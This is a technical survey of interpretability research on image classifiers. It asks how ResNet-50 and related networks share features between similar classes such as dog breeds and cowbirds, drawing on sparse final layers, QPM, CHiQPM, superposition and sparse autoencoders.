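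Five workers judged each pair, for $0.07 apiece. Wong and colleagues discarded blank answers and excluded workers who left more than 80% of their tasks blank. They kept pairs with at least three remaining answers and decided each by a confidence-weighted majority vote.

Workers identified a common pattern in 20% more cases with the thinned layer than with the original. They also judged a smaller fraction of these patterns to be spurious, meaning part of the surroundings. For the thinned layer, they most often described patterns in the colour and shape of objects.

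Thinning changed which features counted as shared, and between which classes. Both versions of the network have the same 2,048 features, so thinning cannot have made any feature clearer. In the original layer, nearly every pair of classes shares at least one feature, and a feature with a weight just above the 5% threshold may matter little to either class. The thinned layer keeps a feature for a class only if it improves the fit, which leaves fewer accidental pairings. The lower fraction of spurious patterns may have the same cause, and it does not show that the thinned network relies less on backgrounds.

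A second crowd-worker study found a larger difference. Workers saw pictures of five features that the adversarially trained network used for a class, but not the class name, and picked which of three photographs best matched the class according to the network. They were right 63% of the time with the thinned layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original layer, because five features are a much smaller part of the evidence it uses, but anyone trying to read a dense layer by eye faces the same difficulty.

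### How much the study says about dogs and birds

Very few of the pairs can have consisted only of dogs or birds. In a random draw of 1,000 pairs, about 14 would be two dog breeds, another 14 a dog and a bird, and three or four two kinds of bird. The draw was close to random for the original layer, because almost every pair qualified. For the thinned layer, pairs of dog breeds would come up more often if breeds share more features than other classes do, but the reported percentages combine all the pairs.

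Wong and colleagues' detailed cases involve people and objects. They mention "dog ears", part of the animal, and "snow", part of the scene, only as examples of patterns a feature might respond to. Their sample task pairs marimbas with ice lollies, which belong to no common category, so a shared feature in the thinned layer need not mean the classes are related. A brown patch on a spaniel and one on a violin would both count as part of the object.

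The method is also least suited to classes that look alike. *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the research, explains that workers saw two classes at once because photographs of a single class share many patterns, only some of which activate the feature. A marimba and an ice lolly share few patterns. Six photographs of Pembroke and Cardigan corgis, however, share pointed ears, a snout, short legs and perhaps a lawn, and a worker can't tell which of these the feature responds to. To separate the ears from the lawn, one would have to pair each corgi with something less similar, such as a fox or a lawnmower.

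Labelling features by only their strongest activations is a further limitation. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) argue in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* that such labels are a good approximation for many purposes but miss valuable information about how a feature behaves. A unit might respond most strongly to a spaniel's long ears and more weakly to any brown fur. Its top photographs would then suggest an ear feature, although in most photographs it would be responding to fur.

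Asking about each class separately is a strength of the design, because a feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Workers found that a chainlink fence was a spurious pattern for "ballplayer", but ImageNet also has a class for chainlink fences, where the fence is the object itself. Similarly, a feature for water could be core for "lakeside" and spurious for a duck.

### Shared features and confusion between classes

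With the thinned layer, Wong and colleagues could compare feature sharing with confusion across all pairs of classes, which the experiment with five redrawn breeds was too small to do. For each pair, they counted the features that appeared on both classes' lists. They also measured how often the network mistook each class for the other, and used the higher rate as the pair's confusion. The number of shared features was significantly correlated with confusion. In the adversarially trained network, "pier" and "suspension bridge" shared at least five features, and the network confused them at rates of 16% and 24%.

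A single shared feature means little, because if each class drew 39 of the 2,048 features at random, about half of all pairs would share at least one. Only about one pair in a thousand would share five or more. Piers and suspension bridges clearly share more features than chance would produce.

The correlation supports the idea that look-alike classes share features. But it covers all 499,500 possible pairs of classes, most of which the network hardly ever confuses, so it could arise merely because two corgi breeds look more alike and share more features than a corgi and a teapot. It therefore doesn't show whether, among dog breeds alone, the network more often confuses the pairs that share more features.

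To trace a particular mistake, in which the network predicts class p for a photograph of class l, Wong and colleagues score each feature i by

γ_i = (W_pi − W_li) f_i

This is the feature's contribution to the wrong class's lead over the right one, and it is zero if the two weights are equal. In the adversarially trained network with a thinned layer, setting just the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected 5,673 mistakes, or 26% of the total. Workers who saw a sample of these photographs without the labels agreed in 71% of cases that the feature's pattern was present, compared with 17% for randomly chosen features. Many errors therefore seem to come from one feature that responds to something actually in the picture, such as a long tail on a Pembroke corgi, but counts more for the wrong class.

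### Does the thinned layer describe the original network?

The accuracy figures give reason to suspect that thinning produces one of many equally good descriptions, rather than revealing the features that the original network shares between classes. The original layer still reaches 55.2% without its ten largest weights per class, so the network must hold much of the same information in several places, and the elastic net selects among them.

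Suppose ResNet-50 has two units, A and B, that respond to snouts and are nearly always active together. The original layer gives both corgi breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan, a weight of 0.75 on each unit. Moving all of a breed's weight to one unit, so that A has 1.5 and B has 0, leaves the logits almost unchanged, and the sum of sizes is still 1.5. The sum of squares rises from 1.125 to 2.25, which favours keeping both units. But Wong and colleagues used an α of 0.99 in their speed tests, and at that setting the whole penalty rises by only 0.4%. Tiny differences between A and B in the training photographs could then determine which unit is kept. If the thinned layer keeps A for Pembroke and B for Cardigan, it will show no snout feature in common, although the original layer used both units for both breeds.

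This problem is probably worse for dogs than for most classes. A network that has to separate 118 breeds is likely to have many units with overlapping responses to dogs, and each breed may keep a different few of them. The thinned layer would then understate how much the breeds share. It could also overstate this by dropping many small breed-specific weights and relying more heavily on a few broad features.

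The elastic net has a single best solution for given values of λ and α, so refitting the layer to the same activations should give the same lists. But the solution depends on the penalty, which the original training did not include.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more general form of the problem. If a dense code works well, a rotated version, in which every feature is a mixture of the old ones, may work just as well. Penalising density rules out many of these rotations. Wong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the network's own units, but their method can't isolate a feature that the network stores as a direction across many units. If the network spreads its snout feature over 30 units that also carry other information, the thinned layer must keep many of them or lose part of the feature.

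The best evidence that the thinned layer is informative about the original network comes from altered photographs. When the researchers inserted a chainlink fence behind people playing basketball or tennis, the thinned network changed its label from the correct "basketball" or "racket" to "ballplayer". Adding water to other pictures changed the label to "snorkel". These edits worked consistently on the thinned network, but only in some cases on the original. This suggests that the original network uses at least some of the associations that thinning finds, though other evidence may outweigh them.

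*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), which searches ImageNet for harmful cues, sets a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the decision for a class by itself. The fence pictures don't quite meet this standard because they still contain people playing sport. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts the images of a class by how strongly a spurious cue is present.

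Researchers have since extended sparsity from the final layer to whole networks, mostly in language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in models trained with mostly zero weights, the subset of connections needed for a task (a "circuit") is about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar performance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), roughly 10% to 15% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had a robust interpretation, against about 1% in a comparable dense model.

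These results confirm that sparse networks are easier to read, but they don't show that sparse networks work like the dense ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tested this by further training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so that its attention heads, which pass information between words, made fewer connections. The paper ranked the heads by importance to two tasks before and after this training, and only about 40% to 50% of the top heads were the same. It treats this as expected, since its aim was to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it.

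Wong and colleagues changed much less, because they kept every feature as it was and refitted only the last step. Their thinned layer should therefore be closer to the original than the sparse version of GPT-2 is to its own. Researchers could check this by applying the removal test to a unit of the original network that the thinned layer assigns to both corgis. The weight-sparse transformer paper describes another method, which is to train linear maps, called bridges, that translate between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. A researcher could then change a feature in the sparse model and observe the effect in the dense one.

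## A network rebuilt to describe each class by five shared features

Wong and colleagues removed most of the final layer's weights without changing the features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) changed both in *QPM* (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model). They cut a ResNet-50 from 2,048 features to 50, described each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by exactly five of those 50, and retrained the network to classify as well as it could within these limits. With so few features, nearly every one has to help describe several classes.

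The researchers wanted to build a classifier whose reasoning people could check, not to study dogs or birds. But their results show how well a network can tell similar breeds and species apart using almost only shared features.

### Choosing fifty features and assigning five to each class

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a trained ResNet-50. For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded one. For smaller datasets they trained their own, with an extra term in the loss that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image.

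2. Choose 50 of the 2,048 features and assign five of them to each class.

3. Replace the final layer with one in which a class has a weight of 1 on its own five features and 0 on the rest, with no biases. A class's logit is then simply the sum of its five features.

4. Freeze that layer and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes through the training photographs, so that each feature adapts to the classes that use it.

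The second step is a binary quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and the quantity to maximise contains products of two unknowns. Let s_d be 1 if feature d is among the chosen 50, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d. The program maximises

Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_e r_de s_d s_e + Σ_d b_d s_d

under three constraints:

- Σ_d s_d = 50 (the network keeps 50 features)

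- Σ_d w_cd s_d = 5 for each class c (each class gets five)

- Σ_d w_cd w_kd s_d ≤ 4 for every two classes c and k (no two classes get the same five)

The number a_cd is the correlation, across the training photographs, between feature d's activation and a label that is 1 for photographs of class c and 0 for all others. The first sum rewards giving each class the features that correlate most with it. The number r_de measures how similar features d and e are in the classes they correlate with, so the second sum penalises choosing two features that correlate with similar classes. The third sum adds a bonus, b_d, for features that respond to a small region of the image.

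On ImageNet the program has about two million unknowns, and a commercial solver takes roughly 11 hours to solve it. To keep the problem manageable, the solver applies the rule against duplicates only to pairs of classes that violated it in an earlier round.

The penalty on similar features also addresses duplicate units, which thinning may split between two similar breeds. Selecting two nearly identical snout units lowers QPM's score. If it selects only one, each corgi breed must either use that unit or do without it.

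Fifty features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five, and even 13 would allow 1,287, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own set. It is harder to find 50 properties that are each useful for many classes. Each feature applies to 100 classes on average (5 × 1,000 / 50), which is more than the number of bird classes in ImageNet and nearly the number of dog classes.

### How much accuracy the limits cost

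Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested QPM on CUB-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table includes a later version of QPM, which Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CHiQPM*, and a layer thinned with Wong and colleagues' method to an average of five features per class.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Features in use | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CUB accuracy (%) |
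|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Thinned final layer, features unchanged | 1,627 (ImageNet), 809 (CUB) | 5 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 74.2 | 85.1 |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 75.3 | 85.3 |

QPM is 16 percentage points more accurate than the thinned layer on ImageNet, although it has far fewer features to choose from. Most of that gain probably comes from retraining, since the original features were not trained to be used five at a time. Doubling the number of features per class to ten raises QPM's accuracy only to 74.5%.

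The 1.9-point loss in accuracy relative to the ordinary network may be an underestimate, because QPM's retraining gave it 40 more passes through ImageNet than the ordinary network had. The average also gives little information about dogs. If the whole loss fell on the 118 breeds, their accuracy would drop by about 16 points and the average would be the same.

CUB is better evidence on look-alike classes because it contains only birds. They include close relatives, such as several kinds of cowbird and sparrow, so CUB is probably a harder test of fine distinctions than ImageNet's more varied birds. QPM loses only 1.5 points of accuracy there compared with an ordinary network, so fifty features, each used for 20 species on average, are enough to separate 200 species almost as well.

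### Measuring whether a feature belongs to one class

A feature could have a weight of 1 for 100 classes and still respond mostly to one of them. Norrenbrock and colleagues check for this with a measure called Class-Independence. For each feature, they subtract its lowest activation from the others, add up the results over the training set, and find the class with the largest share of the total. Class-Independence is 1 minus the average of these largest shares.

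The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 99.4% on ImageNet, which means that a typical feature's top class holds about 0.6% of its activation, not that 99.4% of the features are shared. If the activation were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, each would hold 0.1%, so the top class holds about six times an even share.

QPM scores 99.1% on ImageNet, so the top class accounts for 0.9% of a feature's response. That is very close to the 1% expected from a feature that responds equally to 100 classes and to no others. On CUB, a feature that responds equally to 20 species and to no others would have a top share of 5%, but QPM's top share is 3%. The lower figure suggests that its features also respond somewhat to species they aren't used to describe.

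A high score does not prove that classes share a feature, because a unit that is slightly active for every photograph would score 99.9% and be useless for telling classes apart. The thinned layer on CUB, for example, assigns each class five features from a pool of 809, so each feature is used for only 1.2 species on average (5 × 200 / 809). These features still score 97.8% because they are active for many species, even though the final layer uses most of them as evidence for just one.

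Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore also measure how clearly a feature's "on" and "off" states are separated. They fit two bell curves to its activations, one for low values and one for high, and calculate how little the curves overlap. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scores 71.6% and QPM scores 89.3%. A feature that is clearly on for some photographs, clearly off for others and not tied to one class is a much better candidate for a shared feature than one that only has high Class-Independence.

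Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed *PIP-Net* to explain its decisions through small patches of the image. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), the network assigns each patch to one of many learned "prototypes", and a sparse layer with no negative weights adds up the prototypes to score each class. Each class therefore depends on a short list of features, as in QPM, but the total number of features is not tightly limited.

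On CUB, PIP-Net is 82.0% accurate and uses 731 features, about 12 per species. Its features are much more specific than QPM's. Its Class-Independence is 75.6%, so the top species holds an average of 24.4% of a feature's activation, about eight times the share in QPM. Norrenbrock and colleagues call PIP-Net's features class detectors, which describes the extreme cases, where a single class holds 99% of the activation, better than the average. At 12 features per species, each of the 731 features is used for about 3.3 species on average, and an even split among them would give a top share of 30%.

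The comparison suggests that limiting each class to a few features isn't enough to make classes share them. A network with plenty of features can give each class its own. QPM prevents this by allowing fewer features than there are classes.

Sharing seems to matter less for resistance to misleading backgrounds. The researchers also used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that shows each species against one type of scene during training and against random scenes in the test. The ordinary network's accuracy was 33.8% and QPM's was 64.7%, but PIP-Net reached 59.4% with features that few species share. QPM led PIP-Net by 5.3 points on this test and by 8 points on photographs with their original backgrounds, so QPM's improvement over the ordinary network can't be mainly due to sharing. Thinning alone hardly helped, with an accuracy of 35.6%.

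### Rottweiler, Doberman and coonhound

In the QPM trained on ImageNet, Rottweiler and Doberman share four of their five features. The fifth is a Rottweiler-like head for the Rottweiler and a Doberman-like head for the Doberman. If each class's five features were chosen at random, two classes would share 0.5 features on average, and only about one pair in 9,400 would share four.

Because all the weights are 1, the cancellation argument takes a very simple form here:

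log(p_Rottweiler / p_Doberman) = f_Rottweiler head − f_Doberman head

The four shared features drop out, which leaves the choice between the two breeds to the head features alone.

The network should therefore fail when it can't see the head, and the researchers' examples fit this. QPM labelled a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the head was out of view, and it confused the two breeds when the dog's pose made the shape of the head hard to judge. Such photographs must be fairly rare, since QPM was right on 87% of the two breeds' images, well above its average. Because the failures are selected examples, a stronger test would cover the heads in all the photographs of both breeds and check whether the network still tells them apart better than chance.

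The black and tan coonhound, a hunting dog with similar colouring, has both head features, two of the four features that the other breeds share, and a fifth feature for the neck. It therefore shares three features with the Rottweiler and three with the Doberman. When a photograph shows mainly the head, the network may confuse the coonhound with either breed.

The coonhound's neck feature also belongs to Newfoundlands, bears and pandas, so the network does not use entirely separate features for dogs and other animals. The overlap is plausible because a Newfoundland is a large, shaggy dog with a thick neck. But the papers don't report how many features dogs share with birds. The limit of 50 does not require them to share any, because nine features used only by birds would allow 126 sets of five, more than enough for the 59 bird classes.

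A photograph labelled "Rottweiler" seems to show a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, another large breed with a black, white and tan coat. QPM classified it as a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. The two breeds share only two of their five features. Most of the Rottweiler's features were barely active in the photograph, while those of the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog were active in the expected places. A researcher can use each breed's five features to distinguish a probable labelling error from a mistake by the network.

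### Two cowbirds and a red eye

The shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird are both black, but the bronzed cowbird has a red eye. In QPM's version of CUB, the two share four features and differ in one that responds to the red eye. A Cornell Lab bird guide lists only two differences between the species, eye colour and size. The network could not use size because the researchers cropped each photograph to the bird.

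This example is better supported than the dog example because people have annotated CUB's photographs with 312 attributes, including eye colour. Norrenbrock and colleagues did not train QPM on these annotations, so they could use them to check what the feature responds to. Among photographs of the two cowbirds, the feature's activation was higher when annotators had marked a red eye, and the difference was almost four times its overall average activation. When the eye is not visible, QPM can mistake a bronzed cowbird for a shiny one.

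Across all 200 species, however, the same feature is much less sensitive to red eyes, because it also responds to other things in birds that look nothing like cowbirds. The researchers hypothesize that QPM's features have one meaning among similar classes and several overall. They call their evidence anecdotal because it concerns a single feature.

There is good reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the red-eye feature also responds to a yellow wing patch. The feature then adds to the bronzed cowbird's score on a photograph of a yellow-winged bird, but that class's other four features are mostly inactive, so the mistake has little effect. If the feature responded to something found on the shiny cowbird, it would cause errors immediately, and training would correct it.

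If the hypothesis is right, a weight of 1 for two classes is good evidence of a common property only when the classes also share most of their other features. The four features shared by Rottweiler and Doberman probably mean the same thing for both. It is less clear that the neck feature responds to the same thing in a coonhound and a panda.

### Do similar species get similar sets?

Two well-chosen pairs don't show that similar classes usually share features. For a broader test, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of CUB species that are most alike according to the human annotations. They then calculated what they call Structural Grounding:

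Structural Grounding = (sum of the pairs' similarities in the network) / (sum of their similarities in the annotations)

Both similarities are cosines, which equal 1 for two lists of numbers with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For the network, each species' list is its weights in the final layer. For two sets of five features, the cosine is the number of shared features divided by five, so the cowbirds have a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 in QPM, compared with 0.97 in the annotations.

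QPM's Structural Grounding is 47.9%, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. If all 25 pairs are about as similar in the annotations as the cowbirds, QPM's score corresponds to an average of 2.3 shared features out of five, compared with 0.5 for random sets. The most similar species thus share many more features than they would by chance, but a typical pair shares fewer than the cowbirds do.

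The ordinary network's 34.0% is harder to interpret, because shifting every class's weights equally changes the cosines but not the predictions. The thinned layer's figure of only 2.5% is a more informative comparison, and it means that even near-identical species have almost no features in common there. This fits the suspicion that thinning spreads similar classes over duplicate features, which hides much of the sharing.

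ImageNet has no such annotations, so the researchers compared class names using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. On this measure, QPM scored 34.5%, against 17.9% for the ordinary network. This is weak evidence, because CLIP's text similarities often reflect shared words, as with "lion" and "sea lion". Rottweiler and Doberman ranked only 828th among the most similar pairs, behind pairs such as "hog" and "tank", and "hamster" and "snail". The researchers chose a cut-off of 1,250 pairs partly to include the two dogs.

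### A hierarchy built from shared features

CHiQPM, the later, calibrated and hierarchical version of QPM, makes similar classes share more features. On CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues required at least 100 pairs of species to share four of their five features, up from the roughly 26 pairs that QPM had produced without the requirement. They chose the candidate pairs by how similarly the original network's features responded to the two species. They also set negative activations to zero, so an absent feature adds nothing to a score. Structural Grounding rose to 75.0%, close to the maximum of about 82% for sets that must differ in at least one feature.

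The researchers also had to correct a side effect of training. How strongly the usual loss pushes on a feature depends on the classes that use the feature:

push on a feature = 1 − (total probability of the classes that use it), if the correct class is one of them

Suppose a network is shown a bronzed cowbird and assigns a probability of 70% to that species, 29.99% to the shiny cowbird and 0.01% to all other species combined. The push on the four features that both cowbirds use is 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001, while the push on the red-eye feature is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is 3,000 times as strong. Training therefore pushes the red-eye feature to respond to anything that suggests a bronzed cowbird, which would gradually turn it into a detector for the whole species. Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 4,000 in their own example. The same imbalance should occur in an ordinary network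 whenever two similar breeds have nearly equal weights on their common features.

To counteract this, they added a term that rewards the network when all five features of the correct class are more active than the other 45. With this term, the share of features active in an average test photograph fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, with no loss of accuracy. The features also matched the human annotations more closely.

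CHiQPM can then build a hierarchy of classes for each photograph. It ranks the predicted class's five features by activation. Classes that share the strongest feature form a broad group, and those that also share the second strongest form a narrower group within it. Each group is a set of possible answers. The table gives the results for CUB.

| Strongest features shared with the predicted species | Average number of species in the set | Sets that contain the correct species (%) |
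|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 89.5 |
| 5 (the predicted species alone) | 1.0 | 85.3 |

In one example, a version with three features per species received an image of a bronzed cowbird with a pale eye. Two features indicated a black bird, but the red-eye feature was barely active, so the network returned a set of black bird species that included the correct one.

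The table also provides evidence on whether shared features go with mistakes among look-alike classes. CHiQPM's first answer is wrong for 14.7% of photographs. In 29% of these errors (4.2% of all photographs), the correct species shares the predicted species' four strongest features, although on average only 0.5 other species do. In 76% of errors, the correct species shares at least the strongest feature. But this link is partly built into the network, because the scores of two classes with four features in common can differ only through the fifth and so are bound to be close.

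When the researchers required sets of predicted species to contain the right one 95% of the time, CHiQPM needed an average of nine species per set. A standard method that ignores the hierarchy and includes the most probable species needed 2.4. Some of the species that the network has trouble separating must therefore lie on different branches of the hierarchy.

CHiQPM produces similar comparisons on ImageNet. It distinguishes two breeds of mountain dog by features such as the fur on their ears, and it distinguishes the white stork from the black stork by one feature that responds to a large part of the image.

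### Sharing by design

The main objection to treating QPM as evidence about ordinary ImageNet classifiers is that its design forces classes to share features. QPM assigns five features to each of 1,000 classes but has only 50 in total, so each class can't have its own five. QPM's accuracy shows that shared features are enough to tell similar classes apart, but an ordinary network has 2,048 features and may distinguish them differently.

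However, the design does not dictate which classes share features, so the overlap between classes gives some evidence about the original network. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues did not require similar classes to have overlapping sets. They found that the program already produced more than the 500 pairs they wanted with four features in common. Random sets would give about 53. The program chooses features by their correlations with the labels in the original network, so much of this overlap probably arises because the same units were already active for both classes. That meets the first test of sharing, activation, but does not show that the original final layer used those units for both.

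Retraining also changes the features. In QPM, the average correlation between a feature's activations before and after retraining is 0.855, and in CHiQPM it is 0.776. These figures appear to come from one of the smaller datasets. The features remain recognisable, but a distinction that is clean after retraining, such as the one between two dogs' heads, may have been much less clear in the original network.

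The feature names also call for some caution, because "head" and "neck" are the researchers' descriptions of heat maps that show where a feature is active. These maps seem accurate on CUB but are less reliable on ImageNet, and one CHiQPM feature consistently has much of its activation on the same patch of the picture. Unlike Wong and colleagues, Norrenbrock and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on people.

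The most important evidence against generalising from QPM comes from the choice of starting network. Norrenbrock and colleagues used the older of two trained versions of ResNet-50 in PyTorch, a widely used software library, because the newer version's features were already very class-specific. The newer version's Class-Independence is 92.6%, so a typical feature's top class holds 7.4% of the activation, compared with 0.6% in the older version. When they thinned the newer network's final layer to an average of 1.1 features per class, it still classified 66% of ImageNet correctly, while the older network reached 58.0% with five features per class.

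The two networks have the same architecture and learned the same 1,000 classes, so the difference must come from how they were trained. In the newer one, many classes, possibly including many dog breeds, seem to have a final-layer feature that almost no other class uses. Breeds may still share features in earlier layers, since the network has to build a Pembroke detector from earlier features. Neither Class-Independence nor a thinned final layer would reveal this sharing.

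## Sparse autoencoders trained on images of dog breeds

Single units in earlier layers don't reliably show which features dog breeds share, because many of them respond to unrelated things. A unit that is active for both pugs and robins may represent two separate features rather than one that dogs and birds share.

One explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) also requires that a later step can recover the approximate strength of each feature. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, scores 1,000 classes from 512 units, so the directions for its classes can't all be at right angles to one another.

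### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent a snout, a beak and a lawn. Each feature has a direction, which gives the activations of the two units when that feature is present at strength 1. The snout's direction is (1, 0), the beak's is (0, 1), and the lawn's is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. To read feature j from the activations h, a later layer multiplies h by the feature's direction v_j:

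v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

Here a_j is the strength of feature j in the photograph. The sum is interference from the other features, and a feature at right angles to j adds nothing to it.

| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snout reading | Beak reading | Lawn reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Beak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Lawn | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
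| Snout and beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Unit 1 responds to both snouts and lawns. Its activation is 1 for a pug on a sofa and 0.71 for a robin on a lawn, so a researcher who looked only at this unit might conclude that pugs and robins share a feature.

The last row could be a retriever carrying a duck. Its lawn reading is 1.41, higher than that of a real lawn, although there is no grass in the picture. Such errors matter little if snouts and beaks rarely appear together, so superposition works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

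The amount of interference also depends on how the directions are arranged. In the example, swapping a snout for a beak leaves the lawn reading at 0.71. If the lawn's direction were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same swap would change the reading from 0.71 to −0.71. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine which features interfere.

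### Why confused classes end up in overlapping directions

The final layer's weights also give each class a direction. Stevinson and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on collections of small images, inserted a narrow layer just before the final one, and measured how much two classes overlap by the cosine between their weights. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cats, dogs, trucks and ships, the average size of the cosine was 0.61 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten.

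The overlap between class directions followed a similar pattern across networks that started from different random weights, and "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The researchers suggest that directions overlap more when the network confuses their classes. To test this, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10, where it reached almost 100% accuracy. The class directions were then about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The images of cats and dogs were as similar as before, so the overlap seems to depend on whether the network has trouble telling them apart.

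The usual training rule helps explain this. For a photograph with activations f, training changes the correct class's weights in proportion to (1 − p)f, where p is the probability the network gives that class, and the weights of every other class k in proportion to −p_k f. Suppose an untrained network gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1%, and a Pembroke and a Cardigan corgi produce the same f. After one photograph of each, both corgis' weights have moved by 0.999f − 0.001f = 0.998f, while every other class's weights have moved by −0.002f. The corgis' weights keep moving in the same direction until each breed has a probability of 50%, when the two steps cancel. Their weights can diverge only if the two breeds produce different activations.

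In this example the directions overlap because the breeds share features, but directions can also overlap because there are too few dimensions. Ten classes in two dimensions, for instance, can't all have directions at right angles to each other. ResNet-50's 2,048 units are enough for 1,000 classes to do so, although a network may not use all its dimensions. In a Vision Transformer with 384 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues found that between 6 and 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the number fell as they increased a standard penalty on large weights.

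Overlapping directions also make a network easier to fool. Slightly altering a picture of a truck so that the network labelled it a car also changed the scores for "ship" and "horse". The overlaps predicted these side effects well with two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly with ten (0.16). The study does not cover dog breeds. Because ImageNet networks still often confuse breeds, many breeds probably have overlapping directions, though this should become less common as networks improve.

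### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version, which works as follows:

1. Researchers run many photographs through the original network, which they leave unchanged, and record the activations x of one layer.

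2. An encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The list z has one entry per dictionary feature and is usually much longer than x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active by a positive amount.

3. A decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength.

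4. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly training favours sparse descriptions.

Another version, called TopK, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty and lets the researcher choose directly how many features can be active.

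In the example with two units, the encoder's snout entry could compute unit 1 minus unit 2. The result is 1 for a snout, 0 for a lawn and −1 for a beak. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the entry responds only to snouts, although unit 1 also responds to lawns.

The penalty helps when several descriptions fit equally well. The activations (0.71, 0.71) could mean a lawn at strength 1, or a snout and a beak at 0.71 each. Both reconstruct x exactly, but the lawn adds only 1 to the sum of activations, while the snout and beak add 1.41, so training favours the lawn. Training also favours the lawn for the retriever with the duck, which is wrong because that image has no grass. A lawn at 1.41 adds less to the sum than a snout and a beak at 1 each.

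A dictionary also loses some information, which could be a serious problem for classes that differ only in small details. When Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Interpretability*, 2025) replaced CLIP's activations with reconstructions on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 51.8% to between 47.5% and 49.4%, depending on the method. They also point out that the most important features for reconstruction may not be the most important for classification.

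### Counting the classes that a feature serves

To count how many classes share a dictionary feature, a researcher runs labelled photographs through both networks and records, for each feature and class, how many photographs activate the feature and how strongly. A feature that is active for most Pembrokes and Cardigans but few other dogs may be a shared corgi feature. This count measures only shared activation, which is the simplest test of sharing.

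Olson and colleagues turned such counts into a score for how well a feature matches a group in WordNet. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The score is

coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of ImageNet classes in that group)

A feature active for exactly the two corgis has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. One active for the Pembroke and the Chihuahua scores only 2/118, because the smallest group containing both is "dog". The score therefore underrates features such as pointed ears, which many breeds have but which don't follow WordNet's branches. A feature active for a single class always scores 1, so high coverage alone doesn't show that classes share a feature.

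The researchers trained dictionaries on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learns from images without labels. Of 491,520 dictionary features, 479 had coverage above 0.99. None of the network's 61,440 original units did, and an equally large set of random directions contained only six. Ninety features in layer 36 completely covered a group of several classes, including whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. The whale feature was active for both killer whales and grey whales. These groups are small, and full coverage would be much harder to reach with a feature for all 118 dog breeds.

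At layer 24, most features were active either for one class or for many dissimilar ones, and features that matched whole groups became more common in later layers. DINOv2 may recognise groups earlier than this suggests, because Olson and colleagues examined only the part of the network that summarises the whole image, which holds little information in early layers.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) is more relevant to ImageNet classifiers because it covers InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. It uses TopK dictionaries with 32 active features. In one middle layer, many features respond to particular orientations and poses of animals, while features in two later layers seem specific to species. This order would make sense if the network builds narrower features from pose features, which many animals can share. However, the paper describes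 the later features only tentatively and doesn't report how many classes activate each one.

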